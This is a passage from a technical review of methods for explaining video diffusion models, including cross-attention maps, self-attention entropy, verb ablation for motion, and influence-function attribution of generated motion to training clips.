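If a second head gives all three words the same score, its weights are 0.33 each. Averaging the two heads then gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, so "dog" still leads, but by less. Cole and Grierson found that many of Wan's heads stay muted or flat throughout a generation, so averaging all the heads can weaken the contrast in the map. For images, *Selective Aggregation* proposes scoring the heads by their relevance to a concept and selecting among them.

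To find out when a word is active, Schiber and colleagues add up its weights over all the positions in each latent frame $j$:

$$a^t_i(j) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{frame } j} \bar A^t_{v,i}$$

A small example clip has four latent frames of two tokens each. The weights for "dog" are 0.1 and 0.1 in the first frame, 0.1 and 0.2 in the second, 0.5 and 0.3 in the third, and 0.5 and 0.4 in the fourth. Adding the weights in each frame gives the curve 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, which suggests that the dog appears halfway through. In real clips, Schiber and colleagues leave out the first latent frame because its attention values are unstable.

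The formula limits what a map can show. The weights add up to 1, so the weight on "dog" can fall at a position merely because another word's weight rose. The map also leaves out the values, the vectors that the token receives from the words. A word with a large weight but a very small value vector changes the token very little.

### What the maps look like on video

Cole and Grierson built a tool that records the cross-attention maps of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 while it generates a video. The model has 30 layers with 12 heads each, so every word has 360 maps per denoising step. A web interface shows the average map for each step or layer and the map of any single head.

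They tried four prompts with two starting noises each. The map for "cat" covered the cat, and the map for "car" followed the car across the frame. The map for "kiss" was less precise but brightest around the lips and faces, and the map for "romantic" spread over the whole scene. At step 2 of 15, the video still looked like noise, but the map already showed the rough composition. *AttentionBender* shows the same pattern with a galloping horse. Early in generation, attention to "horse" is higher where the horse will end up.

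*Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026) trains a small transformer on these moving maps. For the prompt "a dog turning left", the transformer takes only the map of "dog" and predicts the composition from how that map changes over time. The method can also obtain maps for real videos by working backwards from the video to a starting point in the latent space and then replaying the denoising.

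The maps do not always separate objects. When a cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" often covered both. Cole and Grierson suggest that attention may reflect the interaction rather than the outline of each object. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool for comparing the maps of pairs of words in image generation. It also warns that the maps are not ground-truth outlines of objects.

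The maps also often pulsed in brightness during a clip, even though they stayed on the right object. Cole and Grierson could not tell whether this came from Wan's compression of time, their way of extracting the maps or attention itself. The pulsing makes the curve described above harder to interpret, because a dip for "dog" need not mean that the dog has left the picture.

Cole and Grierson present these as observations from one model and a few prompts. They found that some maps were noisy or unintelligible, especially for abstract words, and that with longer prompts several words often attended to the same region.

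### Maps for words that are not in the prompt

Like MiniMax H3, the image generator Flux has no separate cross-attention. It processes the prompt and the image in a joint attention operation, using different weights for each, and updates the prompt's vectors from layer to layer. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, found that the outputs of the attention layers give a sharper map than the part of the joint attention map that links words to the image. Their method has four steps:

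1. The user chooses single-word concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each of them into a vector.
2. In each layer, the program passes these vectors through the weights that Flux uses for the prompt, which gives every concept a query, a key and a value.
3. The concepts draw information from the image patches and from one another. The patches and the prompt draw nothing from the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
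4. The program compares the output vector $o_x$ of each patch with the output vector $o_c$ of each concept, and averages the resulting maps over several layers:

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^\top)$$

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps by adding noise to real photographs, running them through Flux and comparing the resulting maps with outlines drawn by people. The table gives the overlap between the mapped and outlined regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the test. Most ImageNet-Segmentation pictures show one central object, while PascalVOC pictures show one or several kinds of object.

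| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind of object | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention on Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Cross-attention part of Flux's maps | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM on the image generator SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |

The largest gap is in pictures with several kinds of object, where a map has to separate one kind from another. Letting the concepts interact also helped. When Helbling and colleagues prevented this, the ImageNet-Segmentation score fell from 71.04 to 61.96.

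The test measures whether a map locates an object in photographs that weren't generated from a prompt. A high score therefore doesn't show that the word "dog" caused a dog to appear. ConceptAttention can also map words that aren't in the prompt. Such a map is useful for checking whether the model represents a sky that the prompt didn't mention, but it can't be used to attribute the sky to the prompt.

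The first version of the paper, from February 2025, tested only images. Helbling and colleagues add in the abstract of the version published later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference, that the method "even seamlessly generalizes to video generation", but the benchmark result in that abstract is still for photographs. In a video model with joint attention like Flux's, the same four steps would give one map per latent frame. Wan would need a different version of the method because its cross-attention layers use the prompt vectors without updating them, so the concept vectors could not be updated alongside them from layer to layer.

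### Changing the maps to change the video

An attention map can look right without being faithful, so evidence that someone can use it to change the video is more valuable than a good-looking picture. Schiber and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind.

Their method, TempoControl, lets the user specify when a word should be visible. The user gives a target $m_i$ for each word $i$, with 0 for the latent frames where it should be absent and 1 where it should be present. During the first five denoising steps, the program computes the word's curve, compares it with the target and adjusts the latent to bring the two closer together. It makes up to 10 adjustments per step and leaves the model's weights alone. Each adjustment lowers this loss:

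$$L = -\text{corr}(m_i, a_i) + 0.3\,L_{\text{magnitude}} + 10\,L_{\text{entropy}}$$

The first term is the correlation between the curve and the target, which is about 0.99 for the four-frame example with a target of 0, 0, 1, 1. Dividing the whole curve by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, but the dog might then be too faint to appear. The magnitude term therefore rewards attention where the target is 1 and penalises it elsewhere. The entropy term keeps the attention from spreading over the whole frame, because that spreading distorted objects in some tests.

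Schiber and colleagues compared TempoControl, applied to a small Wan2.1 model, with the same model when the timing was specified only in the prompt. They used an object detector to check whether each object was visible at the right times. For movement, they checked whether the second with the most optical flow was the one specified in the prompt.

| Test | Timing in the prompt only | With TempoControl |
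|---|---|---|
| One object | 63.94% | 83.56% |
| Two objects | 37.50% | 53.17% |
| Movement | 19% | 54% |

The gain with one object was smaller on a CogVideoX model with 2 billion parameters, from 58.15% to 63.75%.

Adding the timing to the prompt barely changed accuracy on the one-object test (65.18% without it, 63.94% with it) and lowered the image quality score from 59.99% to 53.76%. TempoControl raised the quality score to 56.92%, still below the score for the prompt without timing.

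The accuracy score for absence may be inflated, because if a clip is so distorted that the detector misses the dog, the dog counts as correctly absent. With the correlation term alone, this score rose from 67.38% to 91.50% while image quality fell to 50.96%, and Schiber and colleagues attribute some of the rise to missed detections. But missed detections can't explain the full method's gain in presence, from 60.50% to 79.75%. When fifty computer science graduate students compared pairs of clips, they judged the timing better with TempoControl in 61.51% of comparisons and better without it in 16.94%.

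These results are good evidence that the maps are informative, and TempoControl shows that the curve is reliable enough to use for steering generation. But TempoControl doesn't establish whether the attention weights produce the dog or account for how it moves. It changes the latent, which in turn changes the map. The latent also holds the dog's rough shape, so an adjustment could put a dog into the second half directly, and the map would change as a result. A stricter test would overwrite the cross-attention weights and leave the latent unchanged.

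### Layout and quality in self-attention

The maps discussed so far connect words to the video. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models*, studied self-attention, in which parts of the video draw on one another. They described the maps by their entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention:

$$\mathcal{H}(A) = -\sum_i A_i \log A_i$$

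The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the worked example have an entropy of 0.83. Three equal weights would have the maximum entropy, 1.10, and a single weight of 1 would have an entropy of 0.

Most of the experiments used AnimateDiff, a video model that adds temporal attention (between frames) to an image generator with spatial attention (within each frame). Liu and colleagues replaced the attention map of one layer at a time with either the identity matrix, where each token draws only on itself and entropy is zero, or the uniform matrix, where each token draws equally on all tokens and entropy is at its maximum. They compared the videos before and after each replacement for 93 prompts.

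In the temporal layers, the uniform matrix made videos nearly static. The identity matrix increased movement but made the frames less consistent and lowered the quality of individual images. In the spatial layers, the effects depended on the layer's position in the network. Maps near the beginning and end already had high entropy, so the uniform matrix changed the layout little, while the identity matrix disrupted it. Near the middle, where entropy was lower, the uniform matrix disrupted the layout and the identity matrix had little effect. According to a later passage of the paper, however, the identity matrix changes the layout there too.

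Liu and colleagues concluded that high-entropy maps matter most for image quality and that low-entropy maps hold the layout. They then applied both findings. To improve quality, they steered generation with a version of the model in which they had altered the highest-entropy map. The gains were small. Over 1,746 prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 0.3238 to 0.3295, and motion became slightly less smooth.

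The finding about layout held up better. To edit a video, Liu and colleagues generated a new one from a changed prompt and copied in the lowest-entropy half of the original video's attention maps. They scored how well the change in the video matched the change in the text. Copying the lowest-entropy half scored 0.2475, compared with 0.1888 for copying the maps in all layers and 0.2048 for copying cross-attention maps, as an earlier image method did.

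*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that copying self-attention maps from a video of a car into a generation with a different prompt produced a video that kept the structure of the original and did not follow the new prompt. In another test, meant to change only the car's colour, copying the original maps produced a nearly identical video with a red car.

This makes it hard to explain a whole video by its prompt. The cross-attention map shows where the car is, possibly from an early step, but the self-attention maps can determine the scene's layout even when the prompt describes a different one. The layout also depends on the starting noise. Cross-attention maps are therefore better for explaining why the video contains a car than why the car is on the left.

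### Changing the prompt instead

A researcher can also test the prompt's influence without looking inside the model by using Dehghani's gSMILE, which removes words from the prompt and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Because gSMILE compares finished outputs, it captures a word's influence by every route, including the text encoder and classifier-free guidance. But it gives each word a single score, which doesn't show where or when in a video the word had its effect.

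The linear model also assumes that the effects of words add up. Suppose that removing "red" from "red car" changes the output by 2, and removing "car" changes it by 7. Removing both also changes it by 7, because "red" has no effect without the car. If all versions of the prompt are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives "car" a score of 6 and "red" a score of 1, half the effect of removing "red" from the original prompt. gSMILE reduces this error by giving more weight to versions close to the original. Video prompts contain many such pairs, since a word like "gallops" depends on there being a horse.

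Dehghani tested gSMILE on text from GPT, LLaMA and Claude models and on still images edited by Instruct-Pix2Pix, Img2Img-Turbo and Diffusers-Inpaint. For Instruct-Pix2Pix, gSMILE's scores matched a reference list of important words with an accuracy of 0.957 across different images. The explanations for Diffusers-Inpaint were less accurate. Dehghani lists video generation only as future work.

*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* shows one difficulty with extending the method to video. Without copied attention maps, changing only the colour of the car also changed the camera's perspective and movement, even with the same random seed. gSMILE would attribute all of these changes to the colour word. Averaging over several starting noises would show whether the word affects the camera consistently.

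Removing words also leaves broken sentences, such as "Transform the to it", which a model may handle unpredictably. Dehghani suggests replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the prompt instead. The choice of method matters more for a video service that rewrites prompts, because the rewriting could put a deleted word back.

### Whether the maps help people

Explaining how a prompt influences the output should help people write better prompts, or at least predict what a prompt will produce. Neither *TempoControl* nor *Attention of a Kiss* tested whether it does. The 50 students in the TempoControl study judged finished videos without using the maps, and Cole and Grierson reported their own experience with their tool. For images, Dehghani describes PromptCharm, which displays attention values so that users can refine their prompts.

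Because the composition appears early in Wan's maps, a direct test would be fairly simple. All participants could see the prompt, and half could also see the maps from step 2 of 15. Everyone would then predict where and when each object will appear, and rewrite the prompt if the prediction is not what they want. If the maps help, those who saw them should predict more accurately and need fewer attempts to get the video they want.

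## Whether attention to the prompt accounts for motion

Much of the evidence for prompt maps in video concerns objects, such as where the cat is or when the dog appears. An image method could show most of this one frame at a time. Because video adds movement, the view that attention maps carry over from images also needs evidence that words such as "kicks" and "spins" act through cross-attention and that their maps show what moves and how.

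### Removing the verb from cross-attention

In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for the part of a video model that carries a particular motion, so that they could stop models from showing actions such as kicking and stabbing. They gave Wan2.1 prompts such as "A person kicks another person" and, during generation, set only the verb's vectors to zero in the cross-attention of all 30 layers.

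They measured the result with a motion consistency score (MCS) from X-CLIP, a model that compares videos with text. The score is higher when the clip shows the named motion, so a positive difference means that removing the verb weakened the motion:

$$\Delta_{\text{MCS}} = \text{MCS}_{\text{original}} - \text{MCS}_{\text{verb zeroed}}$$

The score has no familiar unit. For scale, clips of 20 motions from an unmodified CogVideoX model scored from −0.71 for "trip" to 3.55 for "tackle".

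| Verb | Drop in motion score |
|---|---|
| push | +1.53 |
| bite | +1.07 |
| kick | +0.72 |
| headbutt | +0.56 |
| slap | +0.42 |
| punch | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.70 |

The motion became weaker for five of the six verbs. This result is better evidence than a bright attention map because it comes from an intervention.

The prompt may still influence the punching motion despite the result for "punch". The text encoder mixes information between words before cross-attention begins, so the vector for "person" may already contain information about the punch. Liu and Zhang suggest that motion information can spread to other words in this way. An attention map for "punch" would not show that part of the word's influence.

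The figure for "punch" may also be partly chance. Liu and Zhang went on to develop a method called MUTE, which replaces the verb's vectors with the average vector of the encoded prompt at each denoising step. This gives an altered condition $\tilde c$, and the change in the network's prediction estimates what the verb contributes:

$$d_t = v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde c)$$

MUTE subtracts a multiple of $d_t$ during generation. It raised the "punch" score by 0.08 in a comparison of six motions but lowered it by 3.81 in a comparison of 20. The larger comparison used at most three prompts per motion, so a few clips can greatly change the result for one motion.

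The zeroing experiment also lacks a control, such as zeroing a word unrelated to the motion. MUTE included a control on five motions, where subtracting $d_t$ lowered the score by 1.84 and subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered it by 1.19. Nearly two-thirds of the drop could therefore come simply from disturbing the generation. Zeroing a verb is a different kind of change, so the proportion may differ, but some of its average drop of 0.70 could have the same cause.

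The size of $d_t$ at each position gives another kind of prompt map, which shows where the prediction depends on the verb. For "kicking", $d_t$ was largest on the body and the areas the body touched. In the cases Liu and Zhang examined, the peak was more than 20 times the mean. Unlike attention weights, this map reflects the value vectors and everything that later layers do with them. It needs one extra pass of the network per step. It covers only the current step, so it leaves out anything the verb contributed to the latent at earlier steps.

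### Removing the order of the frames

Self-attention could also carry motion, because it connects the frames. Wan marks each token's position with rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of the queries and keys by angles that depend on the position in time, height and width. For a pair of tokens in latent frames $j$ and $j'$, each part that encodes time adds a term of this form to the attention score:

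$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + \kappa\,\omega\,(j-j')\big)$$

Here $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the two parts, $\varphi$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $\omega$ sets how fast the angle changes from frame to frame. In normal use $\kappa$ is 1. Liu and Zhang reduced it to 0, so the distance between frames no longer affected the score and all the frames shared one position in time.

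The videos became nearly static, losing camera and background movement as well as the target action. Liu and Zhang judged this by eye and gave no score for it. They concluded that cross-attention carries information about specific motions and is the better place to remove one, whereas temporal position supports all kinds of movement.

The first part of this conclusion is plausible, with the reservations above. The second part fits the earlier finding that uniform temporal attention makes AnimateDiff's videos nearly static. It shows that the model needs the order of the frames to generate movement, but it doesn't show where the model represents a kick. Liu and Zhang tested only these two parts of the network, so other parts, such as the feed-forward layers, could also carry specific motions.

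Even removing a motion through cross-attention was not very selective. With MUTE, the example clips kept the same person, door and room, but the average structural similarity to the original clips was only 0.31 (identical clips score 1). On CogVideoX, where text and video share one attention layer, MUTE lowered the average motion score from 0.90 to 0.61 but raised it for six of the 20 motions.

Liu and Zhang also tried to remove each motion by retraining Wan's cross-attention weights. The training loss fell by about 97%, but the motion score fell by only 0.23 on average and rose for three of the six motions. They suggest that classifier-free guidance amplifies whatever remains of the verb's influence, which would explain how a large change inside the model can have a small effect on the video.

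### The steps that determine motion

Averaging a word's map over all the denoising steps, as DAAM does for images, assumes that the steps are about equally relevant. Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025), in *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, tested which steps determine the motion and which determine the appearance. Their experiment had three parts:

1. They worked backwards from a real video and its caption to a starting noise from which the model could reproduce the video.
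2. They generated the video again, but over part of the process they used a caption with a different subject and the same movement. They used the original caption for the other steps.
3. They measured how much better the result matched the new caption, using CLIP (a model that compares images with text), and how closely the direction of its optical flow matched the original's.

They did this for 76 videos on ModelScope, Latte and CogVideoX. They tried ranges of noise levels between 1,000 (pure noise) and 0, beginning and ending at multiples of 100.

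Using the new caption for longer made the new subject clearer. Introducing it near the start also changed the movement, even though both captions described the movement in the same way. Introducing it later preserved most of the movement. The best compromise was to switch captions at a noise level between about 700 and 900, depending on the model. The first 10% to 30% of the noise scale therefore has the most influence on the movement.

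The measure doesn't fully separate motion from layout. If a new horse gallops exactly like the original but further to the left, its optical flow no longer lines up with the original's and the similarity falls. The early steps may therefore determine where things are as much as how they move.

Baherwani and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to copy the motion of a single reference video, training only at noise levels above a threshold. Text alignment was best at a threshold of 700 for ModelScope and Latte and 950 for CogVideoX. Latte scored 31.96 at its best threshold, 31.26 when trained at all noise levels and 29.28 without fine-tuning. This suggests that training only on the early, high-noise steps copies less of the reference video's appearance. None of the automatic scores measured whether the motion was right, but in a study with 30 participants, people chose this method as the most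 faithful to the reference motion 45.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the next best of the four methods.

A map averaged over the whole process can therefore hide the steps that matter most for movement. Examining the early maps separately would be better, but the right cut-off for Wan is unknown because it differs between the three models tested, and Wan was not one of them.

### Movement that a word's map misses

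An object can move without changing its position. A wheel spinning on a stand covers the same tokens throughout the clip, so the cross-attention map for "wheel" can look the same whether or not the wheel spins. In *MotionMatcher*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that these maps cannot describe movement that involves no shift in position, such as rotation or non-rigid motion, in which an object changes shape.

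They therefore added the maps of temporal self-attention from Zeroscope, a video model with separate temporal layers in which each position attends to the same position in other frames. A low weight between two frames indicates that the picture has changed a lot at that position.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make both kinds of map match those of a reference video. They scored the new videos by comparing the paths of tracked points with those in the reference videos, using a test set of 42 pairs of videos and texts. Lower scores mean more similar movement.

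| Maps used for fine-tuning | Difference in movement |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention and temporal self-attention | 0.0330 |
| Temporal self-attention only | 0.0360 |
| Cross-attention only | 0.0693 |

Leaving out the cross-attention maps increased the difference by 9%, while leaving out the temporal maps more than doubled it. The cross-attention maps mainly helped put objects in the right place. Without them, the model failed to reproduce all the fish in one reference video. The test set included rotation and non-rigid motion, but the scores combine all types of movement, so they don't measure how much each map contributes to rotation alone.

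Wan and CogVideoX have no separate temporal layers, but some of their self-attention heads play a similar role. In *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention map with two standard patterns, one for temporal heads, which mainly link patches in different frames, and one for spatial heads, which mainly link nearby patches within a frame.

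To see whether a head follows movement, they found the patch in frame $f'$ that receives the largest weight from patch $i$ in frame $f$. The difference between the two positions gives a displacement:

$$D^h_{f,f'}(i) = g\Big(\arg\max_{i'} M^h_{f,f'}(i,i')\Big) - g(i)$$

Here $M^h_{f,f'}$ contains head $h$'s attention weights between the two frames, and $g$ turns a patch number into coordinates. If a patch in column 10 attends most strongly to column 12 of the next frame, the displacement is two columns to the right, or 32 pixels in Wan. In both models, displacements from temporal heads matched optical flow better than those from spatial heads.

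Jung and colleagues then used the displacements to transfer motion from a reference video to a new one that CogVideoX generated. The motion fidelity score was 66.2 with temporal heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with spatial heads. The temporal heads' maps therefore contain usable information about movement. But the method adjusts the latent to match the displacements, as TempoControl does with word maps, so the result doesn't show that these heads produce the movement in an ordinary run.

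In another experiment, perturbing the temporal heads to guide generation raised the motion score by 15%, but it also raised image quality by 14%, so the effect was not specific to motion.

The displacement maps are also sometimes wrong. Without an extra step to match objects by their features, the method sometimes transferred an object's movement to the background. Because it works with whole patches, it also misses fine changes in mouth shape and facial expression. Since the maps connect parts of the video with one another, they can show that a leg moves to the left but not that the word "kicks" made it move.

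Some evidence also suggests that movement depends more on the information tokens pass to one another than on the attention weights. When Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned only the queries and keys of temporal attention, the videos did not noticeably change. Training only the values and the output layer was enough to copy the motion. Since queries and keys determine the weights, the model learned the new movement without direct training of the weights. The weights may still matter for movements the model had already learned.

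### Attention patterns that barely depend on the prompt

Research on faster video generation raises a different objection. If a model's attention looks nearly the same for every prompt, an attention map seems unable to explain what a particular prompt produced.

In *Sparse-vDiT*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated videos from 50 varied prompts and saved the attention map of every head as an image. They used an image classifier to extract features from these images and plotted the features in two dimensions. Maps from the same layer clustered together, and changing the prompt made little difference. Many maps had one of three simple patterns: a diagonal that links neighbouring tokens in a frame, several diagonals that link similar positions across frames, or vertical stripes where a few tokens receive attention from all the others.

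In *ScalingAttention*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar stability in Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo. For each head, they took the regions of the map with the most attention and combined them across many prompts. The combined area barely grew after about 20 prompts. An area found at 480p also covered more than 96% of the important regions at 720p.

These findings are consistent with weights that depend on the prompt. Suppose a video token in one head can draw on four other tokens, A to D. With one prompt its weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and with another they are 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0. The combined area contains A, B and C and may never grow to include D, even though the token draws mainly on A in the first case and C in the second. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that the combined area is stable but that each prompt activates a different part of it.

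Jung and colleagues found that the entropy of the heads followed almost the same pattern for every video, with a similarity of 0.988 out of 1, but the displacement maps from the same heads followed the movement in each video. The earlier experiments with copied self-attention maps also suggest that attention weights differ between videos. If the weights were the same for every video, copying them could not have carried over the structure of the original.

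The stable patterns also mostly show how video tokens attend to each other, not to the prompt. The version of CogVideoX that Chen and colleagues used processes 45,106 tokens at once, of which 226 are text, so attention from video tokens to the prompt covers only about 0.5% of the map's area. In a picture of the map 224 pixels wide, a common input size for image classifiers, this part is about one pixel wide. It could change completely without moving the picture to another cluster. In Wan, the prompt enters through separate cross-attention layers, which the self-attention maps don't include.

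The objection is stronger against explanations based on the general pattern of self-attention. A head may link each patch to the same place in the next frame. If it does this for almost every prompt, that describes how the model works but doesn't explain why one clip contains a kick and another doesn't.

### Using prompt maps for a moving scene

Suppose a model generates a clip from the prompt "a dancer spins on a stage while the camera moves left". The attention map for "dancer" can indicate roughly where the dancer is in each latent frame, and the map's centre traces a path across the picture. But the path doesn't show whether the dancer or the camera moved. The map for "stage" may help, because if both maps shift together, the camera probably moved.

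The map for "spins" can show where the network uses that word, and is best examined at the early steps. But it can't show the direction or speed of the spin, or even confirm that the dancer spins, because a failed clip in which she stands still could have a similar map.

To show that the word "spins" made the dancer spin, a researcher would have to remove it and generate the clip again from the same starting noise. The comparison needs several starting noises and a control, such as removing a word unrelated to the movement. If zeroing the vectors for "spins" has little effect, the text encoder may already have passed some of the word's meaning to the vectors for "dancer". Replacing "spins" with "stands" before the text encoder runs avoids this problem.

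Even a successful test would explain only the part of the movement that the word specifies. "Spins" doesn't determine how the dancer holds her arms or shifts her weight. These details must come from elsewhere, such as the starting noise or the movements the model learned from its training videos.

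## The view that a generated output is best explained by its training data

Some researchers use the training data to explain the details that a prompt leaves open. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) argue that if generated motion reflects the training data, tracing it to influential clips directly shows why a model produces that motion. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) applies the same idea to robots and presents it as a way to interpret their policies.

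A developer can also act on this kind of explanation. If certain demonstrations make a robot drop books, the developer can remove them and retrain the robot. This also tests the explanation, because the robot should then drop fewer books if the explanation was right.

### What an influence function estimates

Suppose a developer gives one training example $z$ a little more weight. Training had found the network weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss, and the extra term $\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ moves that minimum slightly. The gradient of the total loss is zero at a minimum, and differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows where the weights go:

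$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

Let $f(\hat z;\theta)$ be the number to explain, such as the loss on a generated clip $\hat z$. Multiplying its gradient by the movement of the weights gives the influence function:

$$I(\hat z, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the loss on the training example rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where that loss curves sharply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges the movement where the loss is flat. The gradient on the left converts the movement into a change in $f$.

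If $f$ is a loss, a negative influence means the example helps the model produce the output. Many methods drop the minus sign so that helpful examples get high scores. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I/n$.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the prediction is. Suppose it is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best weight is the mean, 3, and $H$ is 1. For a new number, 2, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is −3, so the influence of the 6 is 3, and removing it should change the new number's loss by $-3/3 = -1$. The mean actually drops to 1.5 and the loss to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The formula predicts the right direction but overestimates the size, because it extrapolates from a tiny change and the 6 was a third of the data.

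For large models, the Hessian is also impossible to store. The smallest Wan2.1 model has 1.3 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 1.7 billion billion entries. Practical methods either approximate it or leave it out and compare the two gradients.

### Why denoising makes the estimate noisy and costly

A diffusion model's loss is an average over denoising steps and noise, so a program estimates its gradient from random draws of both. Each draw needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten draws for each of 10,000 clips would take 100,000 passes of each kind.

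The size of the gradient also varies systematically with the step. If a program happens to draw steps with large gradients for one clip, that clip looks influential only because of those steps. Wu and colleagues therefore scale every gradient to length 1 and use the same step and noise for all clips. To save computation, they use only one step, number 751 of 1,000.

The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.66 with scores averaged over ten steps. Wu and colleagues consider this sufficient, but many clips could still rank differently under the two sets of scores.

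Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this sampling noise in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*. If a single draw for a fixed clip has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $K$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/K$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. The researchers reduced the computation by encoding each example once and reusing the result for several draws, and they spread the noise levels evenly over the range instead of leaving them to chance. In data attribution and in a text-to-3D method, their framework reached the usual variance with a third to half of the computation.

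Noise can reorder a ranking. Suppose the true scores of two clips are 0.30 and 0.25, and the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the weaker clip will come out ahead about 31% of the time. Four times as many draws would reduce this to about 16%. The top tenth of a long list may therefore be fairly reliable as a group even if the order of two neighbouring clips is unreliable.

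### Ranking video clips by their movement

Wu and colleagues developed Motive to separate movement from appearance in influence scores. It compares a query video, which shows the movement of interest, with each training clip:

1. A tracking program, AllTracker, estimates the distance $M$ that each pixel moves between frames.
2. Motive rescales these distances over the whole clip to weights between 0 and 1:

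$$W = \frac{M - M_{\min}}{M_{\max} - M_{\min} + 10^{-6}}$$

3. It shrinks the map of weights to the size of the latent, which gives a motion mask.
4. It adds noise to the latent, runs the video model once and multiplies the squared error at each position by the mask. With $F$ frames, the weighted loss is

$$L_{\text{motion}} = \frac{1}{F}\,\text{mean}\big[\,W \cdot (\text{prediction} - \text{target})^2\,\big]$$

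5. It computes the gradient of this loss, compresses it by random projection to 512 numbers and scales the result to length 1.
6. It multiplies the query's compressed gradient by that of each training clip, entry by entry, adds up the products and ranks the clips by the total.

When there are several queries, Motive counts the queries for which each clip scores above a cut-off, and selects the clips with the highest counts. Compressing the gradients loses some accuracy. Rankings from 512 numbers had a correlation of 0.747 with rankings from full gradients, and using 2,048 numbers raised it only to 0.761.

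The division by $F$ is meant to stop long clips from scoring higher just because they are long. But step 5 scales every gradient to length 1, which cancels any constant factor, so the division alone can't change the final ranking. Wu and colleagues also convert every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second, which is probably the correction that matters. Without it, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with clip length, and the top clips for a query about floating had no movement in common. Standardising clip length reduced that correlation by 54%.

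The following invented example shows what the mask does. The query video shows a ball rolling across a lawn. Clip A shows a flag fluttering above the same lawn, and clip B shows a wheel rolling down a street. Suppose that the gradient has only four entries, one for each background and each movement:

| Gradient without the mask | Lawn | Street | Rolling | Fluttering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: ball on the lawn | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
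| Clip A: flag above the lawn | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clip B: wheel on the street | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each gradient has a length of $\sqrt{20}$. Clip A scores 16/20, or 0.80, and clip B scores 4/20, or 0.20, so the clip with the same lawn ranks first. If the mask gives the background a weight of 0.1 and the moving parts a weight of 1, the entries for lawn and street shrink from 4 to 0.4. The scores become 0.04 for clip A and 0.96 for clip B, so the clip with the same movement now ranks first.

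In a real network, the same weights contribute to both appearance and movement, so the two separate less cleanly. The mask shows where something moves but not how, and the gradient from a moving region still includes the texture of the moving object. Camera movement can also make the mask emphasise the wrong region. If a camera follows a galloping horse, the horse stays near the centre of the picture while the background moves past, so the mask gives the background more weight than the horse.

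### Fine-tuning on the selected clips

Wu and colleagues tested Motive mainly on Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and Wan2.2 with 5 billion. They took 10,000 candidate clips for fine-tuning from each of VIDGEN-1M and 4DNeX-10M. The 50 queries covered ten movements, such as rolling, floating, bouncing and stretching. For rolling and floating, the highest-ranked clips included turbulent water and a rotating planet. Cartoons, static footage and clips in which only the camera moved tended to rank low.

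They then fine-tuned the models on the top 10% of the clips and compared them with models fine-tuned on other selections of the same size. The table shows dynamic degree, a measure from the VBench benchmark of how much movement the generated videos contain.

| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1, 1.3B | Wan2.2, 5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| All candidate clips | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| Random 10% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
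| 10% with the most movement | 40.1% | 44.9% |
| 10% chosen with V-JEPA, a video recognition model | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Top 10% by influence, without the mask | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Top 10% by Motive | 47.6% | 48.3% |

Choosing the clips with the most movement worked less well than Motive, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on videos with more movement. Motion smoothness stayed at 96.3% for the smaller model and rose from 97.5% to 97.6% for the larger one, although the abstract reports an improvement.

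Seventeen people also compared pairs of videos. They preferred Motive's videos in 74.1% of comparisons with the original model, and the original model's in 13.6%. In comparisons with videos from influence scores without the mask, they preferred Motive's in 46.9% and the others in 33.1%, and the rest were ties.

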